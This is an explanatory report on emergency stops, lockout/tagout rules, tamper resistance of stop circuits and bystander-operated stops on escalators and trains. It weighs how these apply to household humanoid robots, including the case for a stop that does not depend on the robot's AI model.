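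At a trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability" (Tech Briefs, 2025). Agility had already announced such a button for its robot Digit, so Wise's complaint was about humanoids in general. Wise also listed payload control and safe grippers among the problems that makers had yet to solve.

### Do humanoids refute the rule about pressing?

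Humanoids seem to be a counterexample to clause 4.1.1.6, under which nobody should have to consider the effects before pressing an emergency stop. If pressing the button can make a 30-kilogram robot fall on a toddler, it seems the person pressing it should look first.

But the clause binds designers, so such a fall would show a fault in the design, not the rule. ISO doesn't require an immediate power cut, and a category 1 stop can let the robot sit down first. The designer can also spend months testing what happens when the robot stops mid-stride, while a bystander can't tell by looking whether it is about to lose its balance.

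Bivans wants the industry to move from "brutal stop conditions" to robots that slow down, reroute or pause in proportion to the risk. This is a good argument for better protective stops, which might make emergencies rarer, but it doesn't justify making a person hesitate to stop the robot once an emergency has begun.

A more serious objection is that perhaps no designer can fully comply with the clause. IEEE accepts that makers can reduce the risk of a balancing robot falling but cannot eliminate it. Even the movements that keep a robot upright, such as a sudden step or a swing of the arm, could hit someone. And a category 1 stop needs a working balance controller, which may be what has failed. In that case the robot will probably fall whether or not anyone presses the button, so pressing it adds little danger. The worrying case is a robot that is balancing well but doing something dangerous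 with its arms, and that falls only because someone stopped it.

Nobody has published good figures on how often that would happen. Until a maker can show that it is rare, people should stay out of the robot's falling range, as Agility's barriers ensure in warehouses. A family can't put a barrier around a robot that is meant to help them in the kitchen, so a wide wheeled base is the safer choice for a home. It is also a better safeguard than teaching a seven-year-old to judge a robot's balance before pressing the button.

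## Lockout: who may keep a machine off and who may restart it

A robot that has stopped safely can still start again. In the hypothetical cell with two entrances, people who couldn't see the mechanic behind the press were able to reset every emergency stop and restart the robot.

The mechanic could not have protected himself just by pressing an emergency stop on his way in. Someone who found the button latched could have released it, assuming a colleague had forgotten to. J. J. Keller's *Does activating an emergency stop button or turning off a machine allow* (2025) also explains that neither pressing the button nor turning a power switch to "off" isolates the machine from its energy.

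Lockout deals with both problems, because the mechanic's padlock keeps the energy blocked and he keeps the key. The American rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, dates from 1989. In *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), OSHA expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths and 28,400 injuries that led to lost workdays each year.

### How a worker locks out a machine

The rule covers servicing and maintenance. An authorised employee locks out a machine to service it, and an affected employee operates that machine or works in the area around it. Only the authorised employees doing the servicing may apply the locks, and OSHA requires employers to train them to recognise and isolate each source of energy. Affected employees need to understand what the procedure is for, and everyone else who works nearby must learn not to try to restart a locked machine.

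Suppose the mechanic has come to replace a hydraulic hose on the press. The robot arm and the conveyor could injure him too, so he has to lock out all three machines:

1. He finds out what kinds of energy the machines use, how much of it there is and how to control it. His employer should normally have written this down.
2. He tells the affected employees, including the programmer, that he is about to lock the machines.
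3. He shuts the machines down in an orderly way, so that stopping them doesn't create a new danger.
4. He isolates them by opening the disconnect switches and closing the valves that supply them.
5. He locks each switch and valve in the off position, using padlocks that identify him.
6. He releases the pressure left in the hydraulic lines and props up the raised part of the press, which could otherwise fall.
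7. He verifies that the isolation has worked, for instance by pressing start and seeing that nothing happens.
8. After the repair, he clears away his tools and checks that the machines are intact and everyone is safely out of the way. He then removes his locks and tells the affected employees before anyone starts the machines.

The sixth step would matter a great deal for a household robot, because its battery holds its main energy supply and a raised arm stores a little more.

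The padlocks must be strong enough that removing one without the key takes excessive force or a tool such as bolt cutters. If a switch can't be locked, the worker attaches a warning tag instead, a method called tagout. OSHA wants workers to know that a tag doesn't hold anything in place and "may evoke a false sense of security".

### One lock for each person

When a crew works on a machine, each authorised employee applies a personal lock, often to a shared lockbox. The crew leader locks the switches and puts the keys in the box, and every worker then fastens a padlock to the lid. If five people are working on a press and four have finished, the fifth person's padlock still keeps the box shut, so nobody can get the keys to restart the press.

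OSHA requires one authorised employee to take primary responsibility for a set number of workers and to be able to find out which of them are still exposed. If several crews are involved, someone must coordinate them. Each worker still removes their own lock, so the coordinator can't declare the job finished for them.

Employers also need a procedure for handing over protection between shifts. For example, the incoming mechanic can put her lock on before the outgoing one takes his off, so the press is never unlocked while the repair is unfinished.

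There is one exception to the rule that workers remove their own locks. If a mechanic goes home with the key in his pocket, the employer may have the lock removed, but only under a documented procedure that is as safe as having him do it. The employer must:

- verify that he is not at the facility;
- make all reasonable efforts to contact him and tell him that his lock is gone;
- make sure he knows this before he resumes work there.

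The employer can remove a worker's lock without the worker's agreement, but only when the worker is unavailable. A manager can't use this exception to overrule a mechanic who is standing by the press and refusing to unlock it.

### How well employers follow the rule

Lockout is one of the rules that American employers break most often. It ranked third in OSHA's preliminary list for fiscal 2026, with 1,863 violations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Beyond the Rankings* (2026). It ranked fourth in the final list for fiscal 2025, with 2,562 violations, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final ‘Top 10’ data for FY 2025*. The drop is weak evidence that workplaces became safer, because the 2026 figure is preliminary and the count depends on how many workplaces inspectors visit.

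Many of these violations don't involve a missing lock. Occupational Health & Safety's *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026), which covers 4,771 violations, attributes more than 70% to missing paperwork. That total is far higher than either of OSHA's annual counts, so the figures evidently measure different things. The paperwork matters because a mechanic without a written procedure may lock the electrical switch without knowing about the hydraulic line. But the number of violations is a poor guide to how often people climb into machines that haven't been locked out.

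Good injury figures are also hard to find. ANSI says hazardous energy injures around 50,000 workers a year but gives no source. Individual cases show how serious the injuries can be. Investigators in Washington State linked a paper mill worker's death to poor machine guarding and lockout failures (Occupational Health & Safety, *Washington Report Details Fatal Paper Mill Machine Accident*, 2026). In December 2026, after a worker's amputation, Fuyao Glass America agreed to pay $399,999 in penalties, bring in outside auditors and hire more safety staff for its Ohio plant (Occupational Health & Safety, *Fuyao Agrees to Safety Overhaul After Worker Amputation*, 2026).

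### What the international standard adds

OSHA's rule sets out what employers must do with the machines they have. ISO 14118, a separate standard on unexpected start-up, covers how to design machines that will stay off. ISO published it in 2017 and confirmed it in 2023.

ISO 14118 starts from the observation that automation has made it harder to tell whether a machine has really stopped. An old lathe was either turning or at rest, but a robot standing still may have finished its work or may be waiting for a part. Its next movement would be unexpected to someone nearby even if the robot was following its program. A machine can also start unexpectedly because of a control fault, a badly timed button press, the return of power after a cut, or gravity acting on a raised part.

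The standard's procedure for isolating a machine resembles OSHA's. The worker disconnects every power supply, locks the disconnecting devices, removes or restrains stored energy, and checks that these steps worked. But ISO asks for the lock only "if necessary", and gives the example of an operator who can't check from every position that the power is still off. OSHA generally expects a lock wherever one will fit.

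ISO also accepts that workers won't go through the whole procedure every time they clear a jam. Where people need to enter a danger zone often and briefly, the designer must provide automatic functions that keep the machine from starting. Otherwise workers may do something more dangerous, such as reaching in while the machine is running. Some of these functions keep the stop command active in the control system. Stronger measures disconnect the drive mechanically or immobilise the moving part.

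If the person at the controls can't see every danger zone, the machine must give a warning and then wait long enough for people to get out or prevent the start, for example by pressing an emergency stop. This would have given the mechanic behind the press a chance, but his own padlock would have protected him better, because he wouldn't have had to notice a warning and act on it in time.

Factories can also buy a system that works like a portable lock. *What can I do to prevent machine restart and ensure personnel safety*, a page from the safety interlock maker Fortress, describes a "personnel key" that a worker carries into the machine. Nobody else can restart the machine while the worker has the key. The maker can also design the system so that workers must take the key before going in, which protects those who would otherwise forget.

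### Can software replace the padlock?

American law still does not accept software in place of a lock. The rule that excludes push buttons also excludes all other control circuits, including the most reliable safety controllers. OSHA (2019) confirmed this when it asked the public for information about such controls and robotics.

The voluntary American standard, ANSI/ASSP Z244.1, has moved the other way. Lockout was the preferred method in earlier editions, but the 2024 edition makes alternative methods a "co-equal choice", according to ANSI. Employers who follow it must still use lockout if nobody has completed a risk assessment, or if the task or its hazards are unknown. The new edition also addresses cybersecurity. It doesn't change anyone's legal duties, because a new ANSI standard does not automatically create a federal obligation (Occupational Health & Safety's *Regulatory Updates in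 2027* (2026)).

OSHA now wants to change the rule itself. In its *2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), the Department of Labor promises to "modernize the lockout/tagout standard" so that it recognises new technologies. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* reports that the government's agenda, issued on 3 July, set November 2026 as the date for a proposal. The agenda entry, which SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November* reproduces, classes the change as deregulatory and says that control-circuit devices may have become safer. OSHA appears not to have published a proposal by early December, and a proposal would have no legal force until OSHA made it final.

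3E's *LOTO 4.0* quotes Melissa Peters, a lawyer who testified to a House subcommittee in May, calling the lockout rule "frozen in 1989 technology". She argued that scanners and interlocks can often make a machine safe faster and more reliably than a person following a list of steps. She also thinks that a slow lockout procedure encourages shortcuts, and that many serious incidents happen during quick jobs for which workers don't want to shut down a whole system. In 1996, a federal appeals court had already ruled, in a case against General Motors, that lockout wasn't required where an employer could show that automated systems had eliminated unexpected start-ups.

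Adele Abrams, a lawyer who has handled hundreds of investigations into workplace deaths, agrees that the rule is out of date but is warier of software. She told 3E about a computer-based lockout that nearly killed an electrician. A contractor and the company that had hired it misunderstood each other about the shutdown procedure. When a crew powered down a computer system, equipment that the workers believed they had isolated came back on while the electrician was still working on it. With a padlock, he would have kept the key himself, although a padlock can't prevent every misunderstanding.

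Peters's argument is convincing for a factory worker who clears the same jam twenty times a day. But it is mostly about reliability, and reliable software can still carry out a command from the wrong person. ANSI prefers locks to tags partly because a tag usually doesn't give the worker exclusive control and is more open to malicious tampering. An "off" setting in a robot's app has the same weaknesses if somebody else can log in and change it.

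### Who may stop a machine and who may restart it

Anyone within reach of an emergency stop may press it, but once a worker has locked out a machine, nobody may restart it until that worker agrees or the employer has met the conditions for removing the lock. Taken together, the ISO and OSHA rules imply that anyone should be able to stop a machine but that restarting it requires the consent of the person in danger, although neither organization puts it in those words.

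The difference makes sense because an unnecessary stop usually wastes some time, while a mistaken restart can kill someone. The person inside the machine is also the one most likely to know whether it is safe to start. The mechanic knows that he is in the cell, but the programmer looking in from the east door has to infer whether anyone is there.

The mechanic's key gives him a veto over restarting the press, but it doesn't entitle him to run the machine. This veto doesn't protect anyone who hasn't applied a lock, so someone still has to check the area before the machine restarts.

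The principle is harder to defend at home, where keeping a robot off can also do harm. A factory can usually manage for a day without its press, but someone who relies on a robot to get out of bed may not be able to wait while someone else in the household decides whether to unlock it.

### The robotic lawn mower

Many robotic lawn mowers separate stopping from restarting. Anyone can press the large stop button on top, but the mower won't cut again until someone enters a code. A neighbour can stop a mower that is heading for a sleeping cat, and a child who presses the button can't restart the blades without the code.

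The international standard for these mowers is IEC 60335-2-107, part of IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021). IEC's summary of the changes lists revised requirements for the manual stop, restarting and "disabling devices", and a new test with a probe that represents a standing child's foot, so the committee considered bystanders as well as owners. The summary doesn't mention a code, so it doesn't show that every mower must have one.

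A mower's code also helps deter thieves, which is why the owner chooses it. The neighbour who pressed the button has no say in when the mower restarts. That is reasonable on a lawn, where the neighbour can walk away from the machine, but it would be much less so for a robot that can follow someone into a bedroom.

### Keeping the robot off in case C

With a restart code like those on robot mowers, the frightened partner in case C could stop the robot, but only the owner, who is steering it from work to intimidate the partner, could restart it.

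A personal lock would be much better, because it would stay on even after the owner came home, but applying OSHA's rule at home wouldn't entitle the frightened partner to one. The rule lets workers apply a lock if their job includes servicing the machine. The partner isn't servicing the robot, and is closer to an affected employee, who must be told about a lockout but may not start one. A household rule would have to let people in danger apply a lock, even without the owner's authorisation.

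The exception for absent workers would also cause trouble. An owner in the employer's role could wait until their partner had fled to a friend's house, leave a message and cut off the lock. A factory mechanic who has gone home is out of the machine's reach, so removing his lock is unlikely to hurt him, but the partner in case C has to come back to the same house and robot. Learning beforehand that the lock was gone would help the partner decide whether to return, but it wouldn't make returning safe.

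Homes also have no regulator like OSHA to enforce a lockout. An employer who cuts off a worker's lock without following the procedure risks a citation and a fine, but an abusive partner can threaten whoever holds the key, or buy a second battery if the first is locked in a drawer. A restart lock for household members could keep the robot off, but the owner could still hurt someone by other means.

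The attacker in case B could also use the same lock to keep the robot from calling for help after the assault. On a factory floor, the person who applies the lock is almost always the one it protects, and OSHA's rule depends on that.

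## Tamper resistance: how a stop is kept working and hard to misuse

A worker can lock a machine out only after it has stopped, so someone's safety may depend first on a working stop button. "Tampering" with that button can mean pressing it by accident, disabling it so that it fails when another person needs it in an emergency, or pressing it on purpose for a bad reason, as the attacker does in case B. Machinery standards deal mainly with the first two.

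### Accidental presses

At home, a child, a dog or a laundry basket can bump into the stop button, and an accidental press could make a two-legged robot drop to its knees.

Under clause 4.5 of ISO 13850, which IDEC reproduces, designers should, where practicable, prevent accidental presses by positioning the button carefully, for example away from busy routes. They can also choose a different type, size or shape of button. A protective shroud, a raised guard around the button, is a last resort. IDEC says the standard did not permit shrouds before 2015. European Commission guidance, which predates the 2015 edition, allows for a collar on mobile and construction machines, which sometimes need one to protect the button from knocks and debris. But it rules out full collars in principle, unless tests show that a particular one is suitable.

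Each of these measures can slow down someone who needs the button. A worker can hit an exposed button with a palm, an elbow or a knee, but a shroud may block a blow from the side. Pressing a button recessed into the robot's body takes a fingertip and some aim, which is hard for someone with arthritis or a trapped arm. Moving the button changes who can reach it, though it doesn't make the button harder to press. A button on top of a robot's head is out of reach of toddlers, but also of someone lying on the floor.

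For a home robot, it would be better to accept some accidental presses of the stop button and make them harmless. If the robot sits down gently and a person beside it can restart it in a few seconds, the designer has little reason to hide the button. Controls that start a movement are different, because an accidental press could injure someone. IEC's draft revision of the standard for wireless machine controls requires any collar around an operating control to be at least as tall as the control. The draft treats emergency stops separately.

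### Circuits that survive a fault

BSI (2023) defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents a safety function from working when someone needs it, or makes it less likely to work. An emergency stop can stay broken for months without anyone noticing, because on most days nobody presses it.

Rigid parts force a stop button's contacts open, so the stop doesn't rely on a spring that could break. For wireless remotes, IEC also requires that the stop button never latch without sending the stop command, because someone could see it stay down and assume that the machine had stopped. If the latch breaks, pressing the button must still send the command.

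Another defence is a second circuit. The button has two sets of contacts, each wired separately to a safety controller, so if one set sticks, the other can still stop the robot. The controller can also detect when the two sets give different signals and keep the robot from restarting until someone repairs the fault.

ISO 13849-1, the standard behind the performance levels, sorts these arrangements into five categories, which IFA (2017) describes:

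| Category | Main defence | What one fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| B | Parts suited to the job | Disable the stop |
| 1 | Well-tried parts | Disable the stop, but less often |
| 2 | Regular automatic tests | Disable the stop until a test finds the fault |
| 3 | A design that tolerates any single fault | The stop still works, but undetected faults can build up |
| 4 | The same, with protection against a build-up of faults | The stop still works |

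Duplication helps most when the two circuits fail independently. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being broken when someone presses the button. The chance that both are broken is then:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

A spilled drink could short both circuits at once, in which case the second would add no protection. For categories 2, 3 and 4, designers must therefore score at least 65 out of 100 on a list of measures against shared causes of failure, such as dirt, heat and short circuits.

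The performance level depends on the category, the lifetime of the parts and the share of faults that the tests catch. Level c, the minimum for an emergency stop, allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, and level d allows fewer than one. The designer chooses a level based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. At home, people may be near the robot all day, and a baby or a bedridden person can't move aside, so a strong robot may need a higher level than c.

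These failure rates don't include the chance that someone disables the stop on purpose. IFA notes that designers have to consider this separately, as foreseeable misuse, when they assess the machine's risks.

### When a wireless stop loses its signal

Engineers can wire a stop button so that a broken wire stops the machine, but a wireless button needs another way to fail safely. Under IEC 62745, the wireless standard, the machine must stop automatically if it receives no valid message from the remote within a set time, which should not exceed half a second. A flat battery, radio interference or a user who walks out of range will therefore halt the machine. When the user isn't giving a command, the remote can send neutral messages to maintain the connection.

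At 1 metre a second, a robot could travel half a metre in that time before it began to brake. At NEO's top running speed, it could travel 3.1 metres. Some remotes avoid the wait by sending a stop message when the user presses the button, while others just stop transmitting.

When the wireless connection returns, the machine must not start moving by itself. The user has to restart it with a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. No single fault in the wireless system may disable the stop.

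IEC also limits how often the system may accept a corrupted message as a valid one. For a safety function, the rate of undetected errors must be below 1% of the function's specified failure rate. The designer calculates it as follows:

undetected errors per hour = chance per message × messages per hour × number of receivers

1% of the upper limit for level c is three errors per 100 million hours. A remote that sends 20 messages a second to one robot sends 72,000 an hour, so the chance of an undetected error in any one message must be below about 4 in 10 trillion.

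Signal loss is harder to handle with household robots. A robot that is lowering someone into a chair when the signal drops should finish lowering them, so an automatic stop needs to be designed as carefully as one that a person triggers. If a robot can move only while connected to its remote, a flat battery in the remote will interrupt the housework. That is safe but annoying, and people who disable safety equipment often do so because it annoys them.

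### Why workers disable safeguards

The best-known evidence of tampering comes from a 2006 study by HVBG, a German federation of accident insurers that later became part of DGUV. The study was based on about 1,000 safety experts and more than 200 recorded cases. According to a summary from DGUV, the experts believed that workers had permanently or temporarily defeated the safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. Most of the affected machines were recent models with the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, so old equipment wasn't the main cause.

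The 37% figure is respondents' estimate, not a count. The questionnaire, which DGUV has published, asked them what percentage of safeguards they thought people had defeated. DGUV has since described the result as over a third of safeguards on metalworking machines, which is a narrower claim.

IFA, DGUV's research institute, ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the 839 respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. The sample isn't comparable with the 2006 one because IFA recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, so the lower estimate doesn't establish that the problem has shrunk. However, 57.3% of respondents thought it had shrunk over the previous decade. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the industry that DGUV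 says the earlier study covered, the estimate was 39.6%.

Workers usually disable safeguards to get a job done. Respondents named troubleshooting most often (63.3%), followed by setting up machines (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%). In these jobs a worker may need to watch a moving part up close, and some machines have no safe mode for that. DGUV points out elsewhere that even a rare job can create a lasting danger, because workers don't always restore the safeguard afterwards. The next person to use the machine may not know the safeguard is missing.

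Just over half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. At companies that tolerated the practice, safeguards were defeated on an estimated 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% at other companies. This doesn't prove that tolerance causes the difference, since companies with badly designed machines may have more defeated safeguards to tolerate. More than a fifth of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard.

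EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that studies workplace risks, links defeated safeguards to about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany and attributes this figure to the survey. But none of the survey's 16 questions was about the number of injuries, so it is unclear where the figure comes from.

The later survey covered guards and protective devices such as light barriers, but not emergency stop buttons. Workers probably have less reason to disable a button, because it doesn't get in their way until someone presses it. The results partly support this, since 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 14.9% said so of protective devices, which hinder work less.

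### Removing the motive

ISO has a standard, ISO 14119, for interlocks, which prevent a machine from running while a guard is open. It covers ways to reduce the motive for defeating them as well as ways to make them sturdier. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* describes a four-step process from the previous edition, and the current edition, from 2024, still has a chapter on the subject. In outline, a designer would:

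1. Follow the basic rules for choosing and fitting the interlock.
2. Ask whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat it.
3. Remove that reason if possible, for example by adding a slow mode for watching a jammed part with the guard open.
4. Make the interlock harder to bypass if a motive remains.

The order makes sense because a worker who struggles with a guard twenty times a day has many chances to find a way around it. For the last step, the designer can use a coded interlock, which responds only to its matching part. ISO calls the coding high-level if it has more than 1,000 variations.

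The same approach would suit many problems with a home robot's stop. If a toddler keeps pressing the button and the robot takes five minutes to restart each time, the owner will soon want to disable the button. The designer could shorten the restart, or add a separate pause button so the family uses the emergency stop less often.

A quicker restart discourages people from disabling the stop only if they find it inconvenient. In case C, where one partner uses the robot to confine the other, the owner may want the stop disabled because it works. The robot would therefore also need a stop that is physically hard to disable and that prevents the robot from moving if it detects a fault.

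### Why the stop should bypass the AI, the app and the cloud

A spoken "stop" may have to pass through a microphone, speech recognition, an AI model and perhaps a company's server before it reaches the motors. If any link fails, the robot keeps moving. Suppose there are four links, each of which works 99% of the time, independently of the others:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96

The command would fail about once in 25 attempts. These failures may not be independent, and assuming that they are is risky in an emergency, because a model that caused the emergency may also misinterpret the stop command.

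It is also hard to show that a learned model is reliable enough. Like a balancing robot, it can fail without any part breaking, such as when it misinterprets a screaming child. An app works only if someone has an unlocked phone at hand, and a cloud service can go down or its provider can close the account.

The button should therefore connect to a safety controller on the robot that can stop the motors without relying on the model. This controller may still run software, as the safety computer on Agility's Digit does. On a two-legged robot, it can signal the walking software to lower the robot, start a timer, and cut the power when the time runs out, even if the robot hasn't sat down. The robot might fall, but a faulty model couldn't keep it running indefinitely.

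Voice and app controls are still worth having. The resident in case A can't reach the button but may be able to shout. A spoken command could be another way to trigger the stop, as long as neither the model nor the app can block or release the button.

### Outsiders and stolen accounts

If someone can stop a robot remotely, an intruder may be able to do so too. A wireless machine halts when it loses its signal, so anyone who jams the signal can also halt it. In a factory this costs money, but at home it could leave a person stranded halfway to the bathroom. Making the robot ignore lost signals would be worse, because jamming could then block a real emergency stop.

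IEC's draft revision has a new section on cybersecurity. It grades wireless controls on how well they resist jamming and the replaying of recorded messages. It also makes protection against unauthorised use compulsory, for instance with a key or an access code, whereas the 2017 edition requires this only where a machine needs it. The vote on the draft closed in February 2026, and the European version isn't due until June 2027. An access code should protect only the commands that move the robot, because an emergency stop that needed a code would not be available to everyone at all times.

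A stolen account can be more dangerous than a jammed radio, because it may let an intruder move the robot, undo a stop or remove a resident's access. In February 2026, The Verge reported that a man who wanted to steer his own DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller had gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums. He could drive them and see through their cameras. DJI said it had fixed the flaw. A vacuum cleaner can do little physical harm, but a similar flaw could let a stranger control a robot that lifts people with its arms.

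Researchers have studied tamper resistance less than collisions and falls. A review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), found that most focused on physical safety and that cybersecurity was among the less common subjects.

A sensible precaution is to let remote users stop the robot but never release a stop that someone made at the robot itself. An intruder could then halt the robot but couldn't override the person standing next to it. However, IEC's reset rule requires people to release a wireless stop at the remote that sent it. That makes sense when a colleague is holding the remote, but if an intruder sent the stop, the family would have to wait for the intruder to release it. A home robot therefore needs a way for someone beside it to clear a stop that came from outside.

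In case B, all of this equipment could work perfectly and still help the attacker, because none of the requirements for the button, the circuit or the radio link depends on who uses the stop or why. The attacker presses the button, both sets of contacts open, and the robot stops before it can call for help. If the attacker owns the robot, their account is genuine too. Public transport operators can threaten to punish people who misuse a stop, but at home the victim may be the only witness.

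## Stops that anyone can press: escalators, trains and driverless cars

In 1868, British law first required railways to give passengers a way of raising the alarm. Strangers have had some power to stop public machines ever since, so there is a long record of how they use it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, draws on that record to argue that a stop button works only as part of a larger arrangement of rules, staff and equipment. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, is mainly concerned with halting AI agents, but asks four questions that apply to any machine:

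- What can people stop, how quickly, and could the stop itself hurt someone?
- Who may stop it?
- What evidence is enough to justify stopping it?
- Whose knowledge counts, and does a person need expertise to recognise the danger?

The factory rules mostly cover what a button stops and who can reach it. They include little about what evidence or knowledge a person needs before pressing it, because anyone who senses danger may do so.

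A stop that anyone can press works well for an escalator, because a bystander who sees a trapped passenger knows enough to act. It works badly for a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the leak that operators want to prevent and the danger may show up only on instruments. A home robot can resemble either. Anybody can see that a robot's arm is crushing someone's wrist against a counter, but a visitor who sees a robot gripping an elderly man by the arm may not know whether it is steadying him or holding him against his will.

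### The button that riders walked past

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, just outside Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his neck. Surveillance video shows more than a dozen commuters walking past (Braddish, *Escalator accident*). According to Perez, two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. About 18 minutes passed before a passer-by called 911 (Elevator World, *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*). A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

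The escalator had a marked red stop button that anyone could press. Nobody did, but two people pulled at the man, evidently trying to help, so indifference doesn't fully explain it. They may not have known about the button or thought of it. Others may have taken him for a drunk because he was lying on an escalator before dawn. Video doesn't show which explanation is right. Perez also cites a study of public conflicts caught on camera, in which at least one bystander intervened nine times out of ten. Conflicts differ from accidents, but the study is a reason not to treat Davis as typical.

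After the death, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) ran a campaign reminding riders that they could stop an escalator. On 31 July, a woman fell on the same escalator and her clothing caught in the machinery. This time another rider pressed the button, according to Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026), and the woman escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

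Two incidents aren't enough to show that the campaign worked. Local news had covered the death widely, so riders at Davis had another reason to know about the button. The woman also had someone close by, and WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person directly ahead of her pressed it.

An earlier accident is slightly better evidence that knowing about stop buttons matters. In 2021, an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station suddenly ran backwards and injured nine people. The woman who stopped it told reporters that she already knew escalators had a stop button, so she looked for it and held it down until the steps stopped (NECN's *MBTA investigates Back Bay escalator malfunction that injured 9*).

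The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach. The buttons are at the top and bottom, so a person who falls halfway up a long escalator depends on someone at one end to press one. Staff can also stop the escalator if they are watching. In Washington, a station manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a rider with a pushcart fell backwards, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026).

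A modest lesson for robot makers is that guests won't have read the manual, and some won't think to look for a stop button even when it is in plain view. A household could show visitors the button when they arrive, as the MBTA began doing for its riders only after a death.

### Keeping the button quiet

Perez recounts, from a 1989 newspaper report, that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. Officials ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

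The officials' fear was reasonable. An escalator can make a "glide stop", which brings it to rest gently over 60 inches, or about 1.5 metres, but Washington used this only for routine halts. An emergency stop is abrupt and can throw people off balance. A rough calculation shows why a designer wouldn't simply use the gentle stop every time. If the steps are moving at half a metre a second and slow down evenly, a glide stop takes:

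2 × 1.5 m ÷ 0.5 m/s = 6 seconds

In those six seconds, the steps would drag a trapped scarf another metre and a half. The abrupt stop is better for the person whose scarf is caught, but the gentle one is better for everyone else on the escalator. Designers can reduce this conflict but probably can't eliminate it, which is a problem for the principle that whoever presses the stop should never have to consider the consequences.

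When a prank injures a rider, the rider may have nobody to hold responsible. In a 1997 case against the department store Saks, a Maryland court refused to infer that the store had been negligent. Perez concludes from such cases that when everyone present can stop a machine, it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did.

Even so, Washington's policy was a bad tradeoff. It made pranks rarer by keeping people who might need the button from knowing where it was, and a determined prankster could still find it. Parents might be tempted to do the same with a household robot by not telling a seven-year-old where the stop is. The child in case A, who is the only person free to help when the robot pins someone's forearm, would be as helpless as the riders at Davis.

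### Why a train alarm may not stop the train

Passengers on London's Northern line can pull an emergency alarm in any car. If any part of the train is at a platform, the alarm applies the emergency brake. If the train is between stations, the alarm alerts the driver and the train continues to the next station, where staff can do more to help (Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common*, 2024).

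Between stations, the passenger alarm on a train alerts the driver, who decides what to do, because a tunnel is often the worst place to stop. If a car is filling with smoke, passengers are usually better off staying on a moving train for another minute or two than climbing down beside electrified rails. A halted train also blocks the trains behind it, which may be carrying hundreds of people into the same tunnel.

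Today's alarm is partly a return to the original idea. The 1868 law required only a means of communicating with the crew, but by 1933 the handle carried an instruction to pull it "to stop train".

It also shows designers weighing the consequences in advance. The passenger pulls the same handle in both places and doesn't need to know which effect it will have. A robot's stop could vary similarly, for instance by halting at once on a flat floor but finishing the last step on a staircase. However, the robot on the stairs would still be carrying out a stop, while a train between stations keeps going unless the driver decides otherwise.

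### Two trains that stopped with their doors shut

On 25 August 2013, smoke entered a train as it was leaving Holland Park station, and a passenger pulled the alarm. The train stopped partly in the tunnel. Around 13 people, including some children, climbed out through the ends of the cars during the four minutes before the driver opened the doors that were still at the platform (Paradies (2014), in *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned*). They were at virtually no risk from fire but could have been injured by falling (Thornley (2014), in *Investigators Recommend Changes After Holland Park Evacuation*).

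Almost the same thing happened on a much larger scale at Clapham Common on 5 May 2023. The alarm stopped a departing train with two of its six cars in the tunnel. About 100 of the roughly 500 passengers got out by themselves, many through broken windows.

Both alarms braked the train because part of it was still at the platform, so these incidents are not evidence against alarms that only send a message. The passengers were able to stop the train but were then stuck inside it.

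The driver at Clapham Common couldn't open the doors at the platform without also opening doors into the tunnel. The controller was busy with another incident, and the passengers who answered over the intercom were hard to make out. The driver made no announcement to the whole train for about four and a half minutes.

Meanwhile, a station worker had reached the platform and could have opened the doors from outside. The worker believed this needed a manager's permission and asked for it by radio at 17:44:59. Nine seconds later, passengers began leaving through the doors between the cars, and about 20 seconds after that, someone on the platform broke a window. The manager was closing the station gates and didn't catch the whole request. The worker radioed three more times. At 17:47:20, two minutes and 21 seconds after the first request, the control centre told the worker to open the doors.

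London Underground's rule book already allowed staff to open the doors in an emergency without instructions. But it didn't define an emergency, and RAIB found no evidence that the worker knew about the rule. So the worker, who was standing a metre from frightened people and had the means to help them, waited for unnecessary approval.

The driver had attributed the passengers' reports to "brake dust", the staff's name for a common and usually harmless kind of smoke or smell. Station staff heard such complaints every week. RAIB calls this conclusion a mistake, although it was nearly right about the smoke. Engineers traced the burning smell to debris heating up on part of the braking system, and the fire brigade found no fire. But the driver missed that the passengers had become a danger to themselves. The platform is only 3.7 metres wide, with a track on either side. By chance, a second train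 had pulled in on the far side, which made a fall onto the rails less likely.

The passengers knew that there was smoke and that nobody seemed to be doing anything, while the staff knew that the smoke was probably harmless. Each group needed the other's information, which makes it hard to say whose knowledge should count. The crowd grew more afraid while the two groups failed to share what they knew.

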